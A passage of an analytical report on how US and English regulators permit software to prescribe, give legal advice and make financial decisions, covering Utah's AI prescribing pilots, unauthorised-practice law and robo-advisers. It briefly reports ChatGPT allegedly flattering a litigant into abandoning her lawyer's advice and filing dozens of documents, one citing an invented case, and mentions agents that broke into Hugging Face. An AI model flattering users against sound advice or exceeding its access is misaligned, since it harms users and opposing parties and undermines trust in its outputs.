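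The pilot can expand without a new contract, because the office's director can approve changes to Doctronic's plan in writing. Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than at first, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its first list and hopes to add some later, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A forecaster who watches only for new laws could miss much of this expansion.

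### What happens to a request

The pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A patient pays $4 to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software checks the patient's identity, reads the drug's label from a photograph and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.

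The software must refer the request to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside its guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The software may not renew controlled drugs, start a new drug or change a dose.

Under the contract, the pilot moves from advance approval to later review after 250 patients, and to sampled audit after another 1,000. The contract requires Doctronic to report measures such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no pass marks. Utah does set them for Legion, the company renewing psychiatric prescriptions. Without a pass mark for Doctronic, the office has to judge when the software is ready, and outsiders can't work out when it becomes capable enough.

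The pilot has moved more slowly than expected from the contract's numbers. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, according to company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. At about 257 requests a month, the pilot should have reached its first 250 patients within a month or two. Yet Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in its first phase after seven months.

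One possible reason is that the thresholds now apply separately to each group of medicines, as Nonalgorithmic describes. The contract sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, a class with a fifth of all requests would need about two years to reach 1,250, and the contract would expire first. At the current rate, few if any classes would reach sampled audit before October 2027, though demand may grow, and Doctronic said in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

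### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. In the first round of review, doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases and sided with the software in about two-thirds of them, so at least one doctor agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals. News reports give both 91% and 97% as the rate of agreement.

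The higher figure favors the software because only the disputed cases got a second review. If a second doctor had reviewed every case and been as likely as the first to want more information, both would have objected in 3% of cases, only one in 12%, and neither in 85%. These numbers fit what the State of Utah told its medical board, that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. Because competent doctors often disagree about renewals, agreement is also a rather imprecise measure of safety.

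Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each case based on the information the software had gathered. They had an obvious interest in the result, and they might not have noticed a problem the software never asked about. The state later began an independent review, using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

Before these results, Utah had cited agreement of more than 99%, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). That figure probably came from Doctronic's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study didn't test renewals. Bressman, who proposed licensing clinical AI, argues that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

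The five-month sample was small, at most the 2,317 requests received by the end of September. Even if none of that many cases led to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 770, by the 3/n rule. Doctronic has reported no adverse events. But during the pilot's first phase, a doctor checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so those months are mainly evidence about software and doctors working together, and much weaker evidence about how safe the software would be alone.

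By the end of September, reviewers had flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the software. The software had completed fewer than 600 renewals by then. If the 13 came from that group, the rate was just over 2%, close to the 3% in the first five months. A disagreement doesn't mean a patient was harmed, and Doctronic's own analysis of early disputed cases, which it gave to the office, rated the risk "minor-to-moderate" at most. Still, at 10,000 renewals a month, a 2% rate would mean 200 renewals that doctors would dispute, and an audit of 5–10% would find only about 10 to 20 of them.

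An outside team also tried to make the software misbehave and found potential weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office thinks its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Doctors considered 31% of the software's referrals unnecessary. These made up about 9% of all cases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but it would also change the software while the state was still collecting evidence about it.

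### The medical board and the missing records

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment could spend years on outdated treatment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

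The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would follow. The department also reminded the board that its role was advisory. In many other states the medical board issues licences and disciplines doctors, so a company may find it harder to start there without the board's consent.

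Other medical and consumer groups sided with the board. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe and effective. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that renewals are not a low-risk administrative task. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

Critics also objected that the software lacks access to patients' full health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not reliably the laboratory results, new diagnoses or doctors' notes that might be reasons to stop one. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that these records matter most in long-term conditions, which are what the pilot treats. It considered three policies:

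1. Require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record, or have the patient speak to one of its clinicians by video or phone.
2. Recommend one of those steps, let the patient decline, and record the reason.
3. Change nothing.

The office recommended the second option. It estimated that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider and argued that a strict requirement could exclude many of the people who would benefit most. It also argued that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full record, so the requirement would hold software to a higher standard than people.

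The office's argument about the drug list is weaker. It said mandatory records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose safe use depends on blood tests, and the same memorandum proposed requiring laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for the diuretic chlorthalidone. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a patient who doesn't know her kidneys are failing can answer every question honestly and still get the wrong dose.

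The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has removed it. For the clot-preventing drugs, the office wanted a screening for signs of bleeding at every refill, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that. Such rules probably make the pilot safer, but they also reduce how much work the software can take over.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

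In October 2026 Utah authorised a pilot in which software can start a treatment. Nolla Health's software can prescribe any of eight skin-applied drugs for acne, and the service costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before they take effect and the next 400 afterwards, then audit at least 10% each month.

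Starting a drug is usually harder than renewing one, because no one has made the diagnosis yet. But a poor choice of acne cream seldom does lasting harm. Isotretinoin, the most dangerous common acne drug, can cause severe birth defects, but it falls outside the pilot because American patients take it as a capsule. By the 3/n rule, 500 prescriptions without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. That bound may be low enough when the usual side effect is irritated skin, although doctors would learn little from it about rare misdiagnoses.

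Nolla needs 500 prescriptions to reach sampled audit and Doctronic needs at least 1,250 patients, so Nolla could get there first despite starting nine months later. The risk of the drug may matter more than whether the prescription is new, so renewals may not become autonomous first, even though few doctors support AI writing new prescriptions.

Utah is also testing AI in other kinds of care. The October announcement included physical therapy after childbirth and outside evaluators for the pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists the company August AI alongside Doctronic, Legion and Nolla. Earlier agreements covered dental diagnosis and a therapy programme for young people in some schools. The office has asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 new proposals.

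Two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, have also signed agreements, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Their involvement could matter more than the number of pilots, because health systems hold their patients' records and software that works inside one could avoid the main weakness of Doctronic's service.

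Arizona, Texas and Wyoming have similar sandboxes, and Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona. A second state could move faster by relying on Utah's data, but it could also grant the same permission before Utah has finished its test.

### A licence for software

Sandbox permissions expire, so some companies and researchers want a permanent route. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license medical AI. Many follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Cicero's health-policy director, Adam Meier, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' fears for their income. Doctors do have money at stake, but so do the companies, and nobody's motives determine whether the board is right to worry about side effects and drug interactions.

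Several researchers also want to treat clinical AI more like a clinician. David Blumenthal, a former head of the federal health-technology office, and Bakul Patel, a former FDA official, argued in 2024 that the rules for devices fit generative AI poorly and that the way doctors are overseen would be a better model. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel have proposed licensing clinical AI like clinicians. Bressman and colleagues' plan, which includes examinations and a supervised residency, is among the more detailed.

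Utah's slides for its medical board include a similar option, which divides the work between the FDA and the state. The federal bill, H.R. 238, is much simpler.

| Proposal | Who tests the software | What it needs to practise | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Examiners, then health systems during a supervised residency | A licence limited to certain work | New tests every year |
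| Utah's licensure option | The FDA evaluates training and the state monitors a "digital residency" | A state licence | The licensing division enforces its rules |
| H.R. 238 | The FDA, as a device | A state law letting it prescribe the drug | None beyond existing rules |

National examinations for AI could take years to set up, because an organisation would have to write them and states would have to accept the results. Under H.R. 238, a company could use the FDA's existing routes, but it would still need a law in each state where it wanted to prescribe.

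David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced H.R. 238 in January 2025, after an earlier version failed. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Passing it would not make Doctronic's software a licensed practitioner, because the FDA hasn't authorised the product and Utah's permission comes from a contract. The bill would give companies legal certainty, but they could probably start sooner in a regulatory sandbox with a doctor's name on each prescription.

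Licensing raises some problems that the device rules don't. Doctors hold most of the seats on medical boards, so they would be ruling on products that compete with them. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that North Carolina's dental board, which dentists controlled, was not automatically immune from competition law when it tried to stop non-dentists from offering teeth whitening. A medical board that refused to license software could face a similar lawsuit unless state officials actively supervised its decisions. Legislators could give the job to another agency, as Utah did, but that agency might have less medical expertise. None of the five AI specialists who oversee Doctronic's pilot in Utah is a doctor, although their office says it consulted several doctors before the launch.

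A licence could also make the software seem more broadly competent than it is. Bressman and colleagues try to prevent this by limiting the work each licence covers. But the narrower those limits are, the more the licence resembles an FDA authorisation for a stated use, and the less it helps a company that wants to sell a general AI doctor.

### States that have tightened the rules

Some states have moved in the opposite direction, especially on mental health. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions by itself, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may still use software for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier, with fines of up to $15,000. Utah, meanwhile, was waiving rules so that a company could test AI therapy for young people.

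Federal permission may not override such bans. The FDA selected Limbic's therapy agent for its TEMPO pilot, but whether the agent could operate lawfully in Illinois would depend partly on how much a licensed therapist was involved.

California's restrictions are narrower. Since January 2026 it has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a health-care licence. An earlier state law requires a licensed clinician to make any decision by an insurer to deny care as medically unnecessary. Anyone who expected rules only to loosen would not have predicted this earlier law, which reserved a decision for people just as software was becoming able to make it.

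These differences can lead to very different forecasts, even when both are reasonable. The answer to "Will any US state allow autonomous prescribing by 2028?" is yes if a single state allows it. But Utah has only about 1% of the country's population, so most Americans could still be unable to use such a service.

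## Law: who may give legal advice, and when software has been allowed to

Companies can sell legal software in the United States or England without passing anything like an FDA review. Whether the software may do a lawyer's work depends on how the law defines that work, whether anyone enforces the definition, and whether a licensed person or firm is responsible for the result. Permission can therefore come very quickly, but a company may sell a product for years without knowing whether it is legal.

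### What only lawyers may do

In the US, unauthorised practice of law is the offence of providing legal services without a licence. Each state defines it separately, often very broadly. In Texas it includes preparing a will, contract or other document whose legal effect someone must carefully determine, according to a 1999 bill analysis from the Texas Legislative Reference Library. People may represent themselves in court, but an unlicensed friend may not represent them.

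England and Wales reserve much less. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six activities: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone who does any of these without authorisation risks up to two years in prison. Legal advice is not on the list, as the Court of Appeal noted in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), so in general anyone may give it, and a company may sell a chatbot that does. Immigration advice is an exception, because a separate law restricts it to regulated advisers.

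Neither country has an agreed error rate for legal work, and it would be hard to set one. Good lawyers disagree about the same contract, and a client can lose a case that the lawyer handled well. A badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the person who signed it dies, perhaps 30 years later. Regulators mostly examine lawyers before they start practicing and then wait for complaints.

### Quicken Family Lawyer

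In the 1990s an Iowa company, Parsons Technology, sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that provided wills and other legal forms with instructions for completing them. The Texas committee that enforces the ban on unauthorised practice of law sued the company. The committee had six lawyers and three members of the public, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, a summary for law students.

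In January 1999 a federal judge ruled that selling the program amounted to practising law. He barred Parsons from selling two versions of it in Texas, according to the Fifth Circuit's *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* (1999). The ruling depended on the state's definition of practising law, not on whether the program produced good wills. A book of blank forms would have been legal, but the program asked questions and adapted the document to the answers.

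The Texas legislature responded by changing the definition of the practice of law to exempt books, forms and software that "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. On 29 June 1999 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, vacated the ban because the law had changed. The program had been illegal for about five months, and it became legal without any new evidence about its quality.

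A statute can therefore permit software very quickly, though this case probably makes legislation look faster than it usually is. Parsons already had a product on the market, so legislators were restoring something people had recently been able to buy. They also accepted a printed warning as the safeguard, whereas under the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, adding "talk to your doctor" would earn no credit.

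State supreme courts usually claim the power to decide who may practise law, so legislators can't always settle the question themselves. In 1961 Arizona's highest court held that estate agents were practising law when they drew up sale documents. The agents had to seek an amendment to the state constitution, which voters approved by a wide margin in 1962.

North Carolina took longer. Its State Bar ordered LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents from customers' answers, to stop in 2008. The two sides settled in 2015, and in 2016 the legislature exempted such websites if a licensed lawyer had reviewed each template. LegalZoom kept operating throughout, so eight years of legal uncertainty harmed it much less than eight years without FDA authorisation would harm a device maker.

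LegalZoom also faced suits in Missouri and California, which *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against* (2019) compares with the North Carolina dispute. In Missouri, a federal judge again accepted blank forms but not a service that used customers' answers to write the document. In a California bankruptcy case, a federal appeals court held a software seller liable for practicing law without authorization, according to FindLaw's *Software Provider Liable for Unauthorized Practice of Law in Ninth Circuit*. The software chose which property a bankrupt person should claim to keep and supplied the legal citations, and the seller's advertising compared it to a top bankruptcy lawyer. The court limited its ruling to those facts and left open whether the software would have counted as unauthorized practice without the advertising.

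By this reasoning, a modern language model looks much more like a lawyer than Quicken Family Lawyer did, because it can choose the argument as well as the form. A company selling one has to rely on exemptions like the Texas one, on disclaimers, or on not being sued. The Texas exemption doesn't exclude chatbots, but legislators wrote it for products that fill in forms, and a court might read it narrowly.

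### The chatbot that reopened a settled case

People who represent themselves in court already use AI heavily, though the courts have not settled the question and no regulator has given permission. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of these litigants' filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The figure is rough because tools that detect AI writing make mistakes. It is hard to say whether the software has performed an act reserved for lawyers, because the self-represented person files the document and is responsible for it.

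Nippon Life, an insurer, is asking a federal court in Illinois to rule that OpenAI practiced law without a license through ChatGPT. Nippon says Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. She allegedly gave their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it said he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and, Nippon says, used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, including one with an invented citation.

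Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. It relied on an older Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than the state's 1917 law banning corporations from providing legal services. That choice makes its case easier for OpenAI to challenge.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and that a program which predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Kalish thinks these positions are inconsistent, but they seem compatible, since a legal textbook can also be useful without having any intent. Nippon makes a better reply, that the relevant intent and responsibility are OpenAI's own because it trained and sold the product. Nippon also cites OpenAI's description of the agents that broke into Hugging Face as "hyperfocused"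 on their goal.

The case was still pending in October 2026. A ruling against OpenAI would not directly bind other states, and it might lead companies to ask legislators for an exemption, as happened in Texas. But the plaintiff is neither a client nor a regulator. If opposing parties in a lawsuit can recover their costs from the chatbot's maker, the maker faces a financial risk even where nobody enforces the licensing rules.

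### Utah's other sandbox, and Arizona's law firms

The Utah Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services in 2020, well before the state's medical one. It lets firms owned by non-lawyers, and advisers who are not lawyers, offer services that the ordinary rules forbid. The court set no maximum error rate, but the Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three harms to report: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to use one's rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of an unnecessary or inappropriate service.

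IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, reports in its *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* that by January 2024 providers had delivered more than 76,000 services and drawn 14 complaints, nine of which involved one of those harms. That is about one such complaint per 8,400 services, or 0.012%, slightly above the "fewer than 0.01%" that IAALS gives.

That rate depends on clients reporting harm, but a client with a bad will or a missed deadline may never find out, and one who does may not know about the form. If only one harmed client in 20 complained, the true rate would be about one in 420. IAALS also describes three quality audits that found no substantial harm, but these concentrated on providers with a moderate degree of innovation. Lawyers took part in 79% of the delivery models, up from 72% earlier. Like the first months of Doctronic's pilot, the record mostly covers people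 working with new methods and offers little evidence about software alone.

Arizona's Supreme Court voted in 2020 to let non-lawyers own law firms, starting in January 2021, and in 2025 it licensed a firm owned by the accounting company KPMG. Outside owners can put far more money into software than most lawyers' partnerships can. But the firms still need licensed people to do the legal work, so the reform makes autonomous use of AI easier to finance without permitting it.

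### The "robot lawyer" and its advertising

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, charged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the chatbot's legal work. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In January 2025 the commission voted 5–0 to finalise the order, which required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify subscribers.

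The FTC's order requires DoNotPay to have good evidence before it advertises its service as equal to a human lawyer. This is about as close as American law comes to an evidence standard for legal software, and it applies to advertising claims rather than to the legal work itself. DoNotPay may still help people with legal problems if it describes the service accurately, so the order is not a ban on AI lawyers. A rival that never compares itself with a lawyer may not have to prove that it is equal to one.

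### English firms that sell software's work

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, has taken a simpler approach by authorising firms, which may then use software to deliver their services. In spring 2025, the SRA authorised Garfield, the first firm built around an AI system. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

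Approval took eight months, according to the Law Gazette, and Garfield's co-founder Philip Young said the regulator "put me through a grilling". The SRA asked how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and manage invented content. It required that the system never propose case law, which language models are especially prone to inventing, and that the client approve every step, but it didn't publish a pass mark. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Garfield as licensed for five of the six reserved activities and Young, a solicitor, as its head of legal practice.

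The SRA said that Garfield "is not autonomous". Requiring a client's approval wouldn't by itself rule out autonomy under the definition used here, because clients aren't licensed. But at launch Young checked every output. In April 2026 a lawyer still checked any document that a language model had drafted, according to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026). Young told Thomas that his lawyers rarely need to change anything and that human review might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He gave no figures, and he would save money by dropping the review.

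Two later firms differ in how much a lawyer sees.

| Firm | Work | Date | Lawyer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | Small debt claims | Authorised spring 2025 | Checks documents drafted by a language model |
| LawFairy | Immigration assessments | Authorised February 2026 | Joins if the client chooses to pay for one |
| Conclusive Legal | Civil litigation and document review | Launched November 2026 | Checks everything |

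LawFairy's software may already work autonomously. For £149 it assesses which of more than 70 immigration and nationality routes suits an applicant, who then decides whether to hire a solicitor as well. Only regulated advisers may give immigration advice, and the public descriptions of the service don't mention a lawyer checking each assessment. If no lawyer does, permission for software to perform this narrow task autonomously dates from February 2026. An SRA spokesperson told Thomas that the firm went through the same authorisation process as any other.

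This milestone is smaller than it sounds because LawFairy's conclusions come from rules that people wrote in advance. Generative AI helps with the interface but doesn't decide the answer (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*). The software flags cases that need judgment, such as whether an applicant is believable. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an international working group on AI, warned that such a system may fail to detect that a case falls under an exception missing from its rules.

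In the firm's first completed consumer case, a human adviser had prepared a Swiss man's visa application in the wrong category, and the software found the right one. A solicitor then found other unresolved issues and took the application through to approval in September 2026.

Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) reports a rare accuracy figure from Conclusive's founder, Jessica Fitzgerald: the firm's system found 151 of 152 problems that testers had planted in a document. If the problems were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 3%. But they were all in one document, and the figure doesn't include false alarms. The result is a useful check on the firm's product, but far too little evidence to justify removing the solicitor.

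The SRA has also become more worried about careless use of AI. In August 2026 it warned about invented cases and leaks of confidential information, after AI mistakes at firms including Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell (Cox (2026), in *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’*). Those firms employ plenty of lawyers who could have checked the work, so having licensed reviewers available does not guarantee a careful review.

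### How closely a solicitor must supervise

An English dispute over £50,000 in unpaid legal fees may affect automation more than any of these firms do. A debt-recovery firm let an employee who was not authorised to practise start the court claim. In September 2025 a High Court judge held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Many firms had for years let unauthorised staff conduct litigation under supervision.

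The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the Court of Appeal that a solicitor must approve every claim before staff file it. It later accepted an exception that the SRA proposed for routine work such as simple debt claims. In March 2026 the court allowed the appeal and rejected the stricter requirement. An unauthorised person may do any litigation task on a solicitor's behalf if the solicitor stays responsible and supervises properly. For routine work, regular meetings and sample checks may be enough.

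Software works autonomously when a solicitor checks only a sample of routine claims instead of approving each one. If the court's reasoning also covers software, an English solicitor could let a program issue debt claims and read only some of them, without new legislation. However, the main points of the judgment concern human staff, who, unlike software, can lose their jobs or be disciplined by the regulator. The court left the details of supervision to the regulators, so permission could come in a few lines of SRA guidance or in the conditions a regulator sets for one firm.

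The ruling helps much less when no solicitor is involved. People may conduct their own cases, but they can't transfer that right to someone unauthorised. A company that took responsibility for filing claims on their behalf could be committing an offence, but just delivering the papers would not be one. A chatbot that drafts a claim for its user to file carries less legal risk than an agent that runs the case.

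Lawyers may not welcome the role this leaves them. Akber Datoo, writing in the Law Gazette, compares the supervising lawyer to a fuse, which is there to absorb the damage when something goes wrong but doesn't direct the current. A solicitor who samples one claim in 50 is legally responsible for the 49 they haven't seen. Insurers may care about that more than the SRA does, and their premiums could limit how far firms reduce checking.

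### Arbitration, where consent can replace a licence

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept the decision of a private arbitrator. The arbitrator generally needs no law licence, because the authority to decide comes from the parties' agreement. Two companies could therefore agree in their contract to have software decide a dispute over a late delivery, without asking a bar association.

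Parties who let software arbitrate their dispute might still need a court if the loser refused to pay. American courts seldom overturn an arbitration award merely because it is wrong. They look mainly for problems such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator who exceeded the powers granted by the contract. Software could therefore satisfy the law without proof that it decides well, though a court would first have to accept that it can be an arbitrator. The federal arbitration statute doesn't say that arbitrators must be human, but Dutch law and French law on domestic arbitration do.

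In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews and issues each decision, so every case still needs human approval. The equivalent of a permission date would be the first time a court enforces an award that no person reviewed.

Consent is a good substitute for a licence when both sides are businesses with lawyers, but a poor one when a phone company puts the clause deep in its customer terms. Courts and legislators are likely to treat those cases differently, so a first arbitration award between two builders would be little guide to how they will treat consumer disputes.

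### Whom the rules protect

The argument that licensing protects clients dates back to at least 1841, when the Illinois Supreme Court said that the state's law guarded people against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", in a passage Kalish quotes. If Nippon's account is accurate, Dela Torre is a modern example. She had correct advice from a lawyer, but relied instead on a chatbot that flattered her and filed dozens of documents in a case she had already settled. The other side had to pay to answer them. Licensing rules also protect people like them, who didn't choose the adviser.

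Critics reply that the rules expanded as lawyers faced new competitors. In the first half of the nineteenth century, many American states let almost anyone practise law. Kalish writes that lawyers later began to lose work to corporations, and Illinois passed its ban on corporate legal services in 1917. When Texas took action against Quicken Family Lawyer, a critic named Myers told Government Technology that professions were responding to competition from software with "old-fashioned" regulation.

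Lawyers have often decided where their own monopoly ends. In 1977 a federal court found that the Virginia State Bar had broken competition law by issuing opinions on what counted as unauthorised practice while threatening discipline. An appeals court vacated that decision on procedural grounds and the parties settled, which left the question open, according to The Florida Bar. The Supreme Court's later ruling on North Carolina's dentists makes a similar challenge to a bar more plausible. In England, a paper by the legal scholar Stephen Mayson, quoted by Nelson in the New Law Journal, called the six reserved legal activities "historical anachronisms" that often came from political bargaining.

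A rule can begin as protection for lawyers and still help clients, so its history doesn't show whether it works. England is a better test, because it lets unlicensed people sell most legal advice that many American states would restrict. The English system would be hard to sustain if such advice were usually disastrous. But nobody has a good count of the harm in either country, and England prevents some of it by letting only authorized people start a lawsuit for someone else.

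The comparison with a competent lawyer also leaves out people who have no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For them, mediocre software may well be an improvement, as an imperfect eye test was for diabetics who never saw a specialist. This argument is strongest for explaining an eviction notice or recovering a small debt, and much weaker for a client like Dela Torre, who already had a lawyer and was unhappy with the lawyer's answer.

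## Finance: automated advice, lending and property valuation

Financial regulators mostly license firms and supervise their conduct. A bank needs a charter and an investment adviser has to register, but the law seldom requires a licensed person to make each decision. A firm with the right permission can therefore hand decisions to software without applying for a new licence. By the definition used here, some financial software has worked autonomously for more than 15 years.

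| Work | What US law requires | How software took it over | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer lending | No discrimination, and reasons for each refusal | Lenders adopted scores; a statistical test applies only if the score uses age | Rules from the mid-1970s |
| Investment advice | Registration as an adviser | Automated advisers registered like any others | Launches from 2010, guidance in 2017 |
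| Home valuation | A licensed appraiser for many mortgages | Regulators exempted more and more loans | Law of 1989, quality rule of 2024 |
| Share trading | Registration as a broker | Brokers automated their trading; designers later had to register | Rule approved in 2016 |

### Lending by score

American lenders used statistical scores before any federal rule covered them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, age and several other grounds. Including age was difficult because it helps predict who will repay, and some lenders' scorecards already used it.

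Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may use age in a credit score only if the scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and the lender may not mark applicants down for being 62 or older. Age is the only protected characteristic that a score may include, according to Federal Reserve testimony to Congress (2010).

The legal database Lexaris reproduces the definition, which covers any system that evaluates applicants "mechanically". To pass the test, a system has to meet four conditions:

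1. Its data must come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
2. Its purpose must be to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business.
3. Its developers must build and validate it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender must revalidate it from time to time and adjust it if its predictions get worse.

A lender has to show that a credit score separates good risks from bad ones, but the score doesn't have to meet a minimum accuracy, and the lender doesn't have to show that it outperforms a loan officer.

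Suppose a lender scores 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted, and sorts them by score into five equal groups. If the default rates from the worst group to the best are 12%, 6%, 4%, 2% and 1%, the score clearly predicts default. Refusing the worst fifth would have avoided 240 of the 500 defaults. The margin of error on the 12% figure is only about 1.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between the two worst groups. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, a lender can collect this evidence in a year or two, because defaults are common and show up in its own accounts.

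A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a score that is wrong about them can keep passing its validation. BankersOnline, a compliance site for bankers, reports that consumer advocates have argued that scoring may perpetuate past discrimination. If lenders once refused most applicants from a neighbourhood, the records will contain few people from there with a history of repayment.

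Lenders can also easily avoid the test. According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems under Reg B*, a score that leaves out age doesn't have to meet it. The regulation then treats the system as "judgmental", the same category as a loan officer's opinion, but the lender can still automate the decision. Credit bureaus took this route by leaving age out of their scores. Forecasters should therefore be careful about using Regulation B as a model for approving AI, since most lenders could automate without passing its best-known test.

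Every lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons if asked, and most send them without being asked. "Your score was too low" isn't specific enough. A lender that uses a complex model has to work out which factors counted against each applicant, which is harder than it is with a points-based scorecard.

Before credit scoring, a loan officer read each application and judged the borrower. With a scorecard, head office could set a cutoff for every branch and leave only the exceptions to officers. Lenders could also approve people they had never met, and the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) links scoring to the growth of national credit markets. It is hard to date when software took over lending decisions, because many loan officers also used a score as one factor in their own decisions.

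### Automated advisers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires most firms that give investment advice for pay to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state. The SEC has 45 days to accept an application or begin proceedings to refuse it, and it doesn't test whether the firm's advice is good.

Betterment opened an automated service in 2010, and Wealthfront followed in 2011. Customers answered questions about their goals, income and tolerance for losses. The software chose a mix of funds and later bought and sold to keep the mix on target. No licensed person had to check each portfolio, so the software performed a reserved act autonomously from the start. The SEC had partly prepared for this with a 2002 rule that let firms advising through interactive websites register with it instead of with many states.

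Automated investment advice was narrow enough for simple software. Putting a 30-year-old's savings into cheap, diversified funds doesn't require forecasting the stock market. Nobody had to prove that the software matched a good human adviser at every part of the job, such as talking a frightened client out of selling in a crash.

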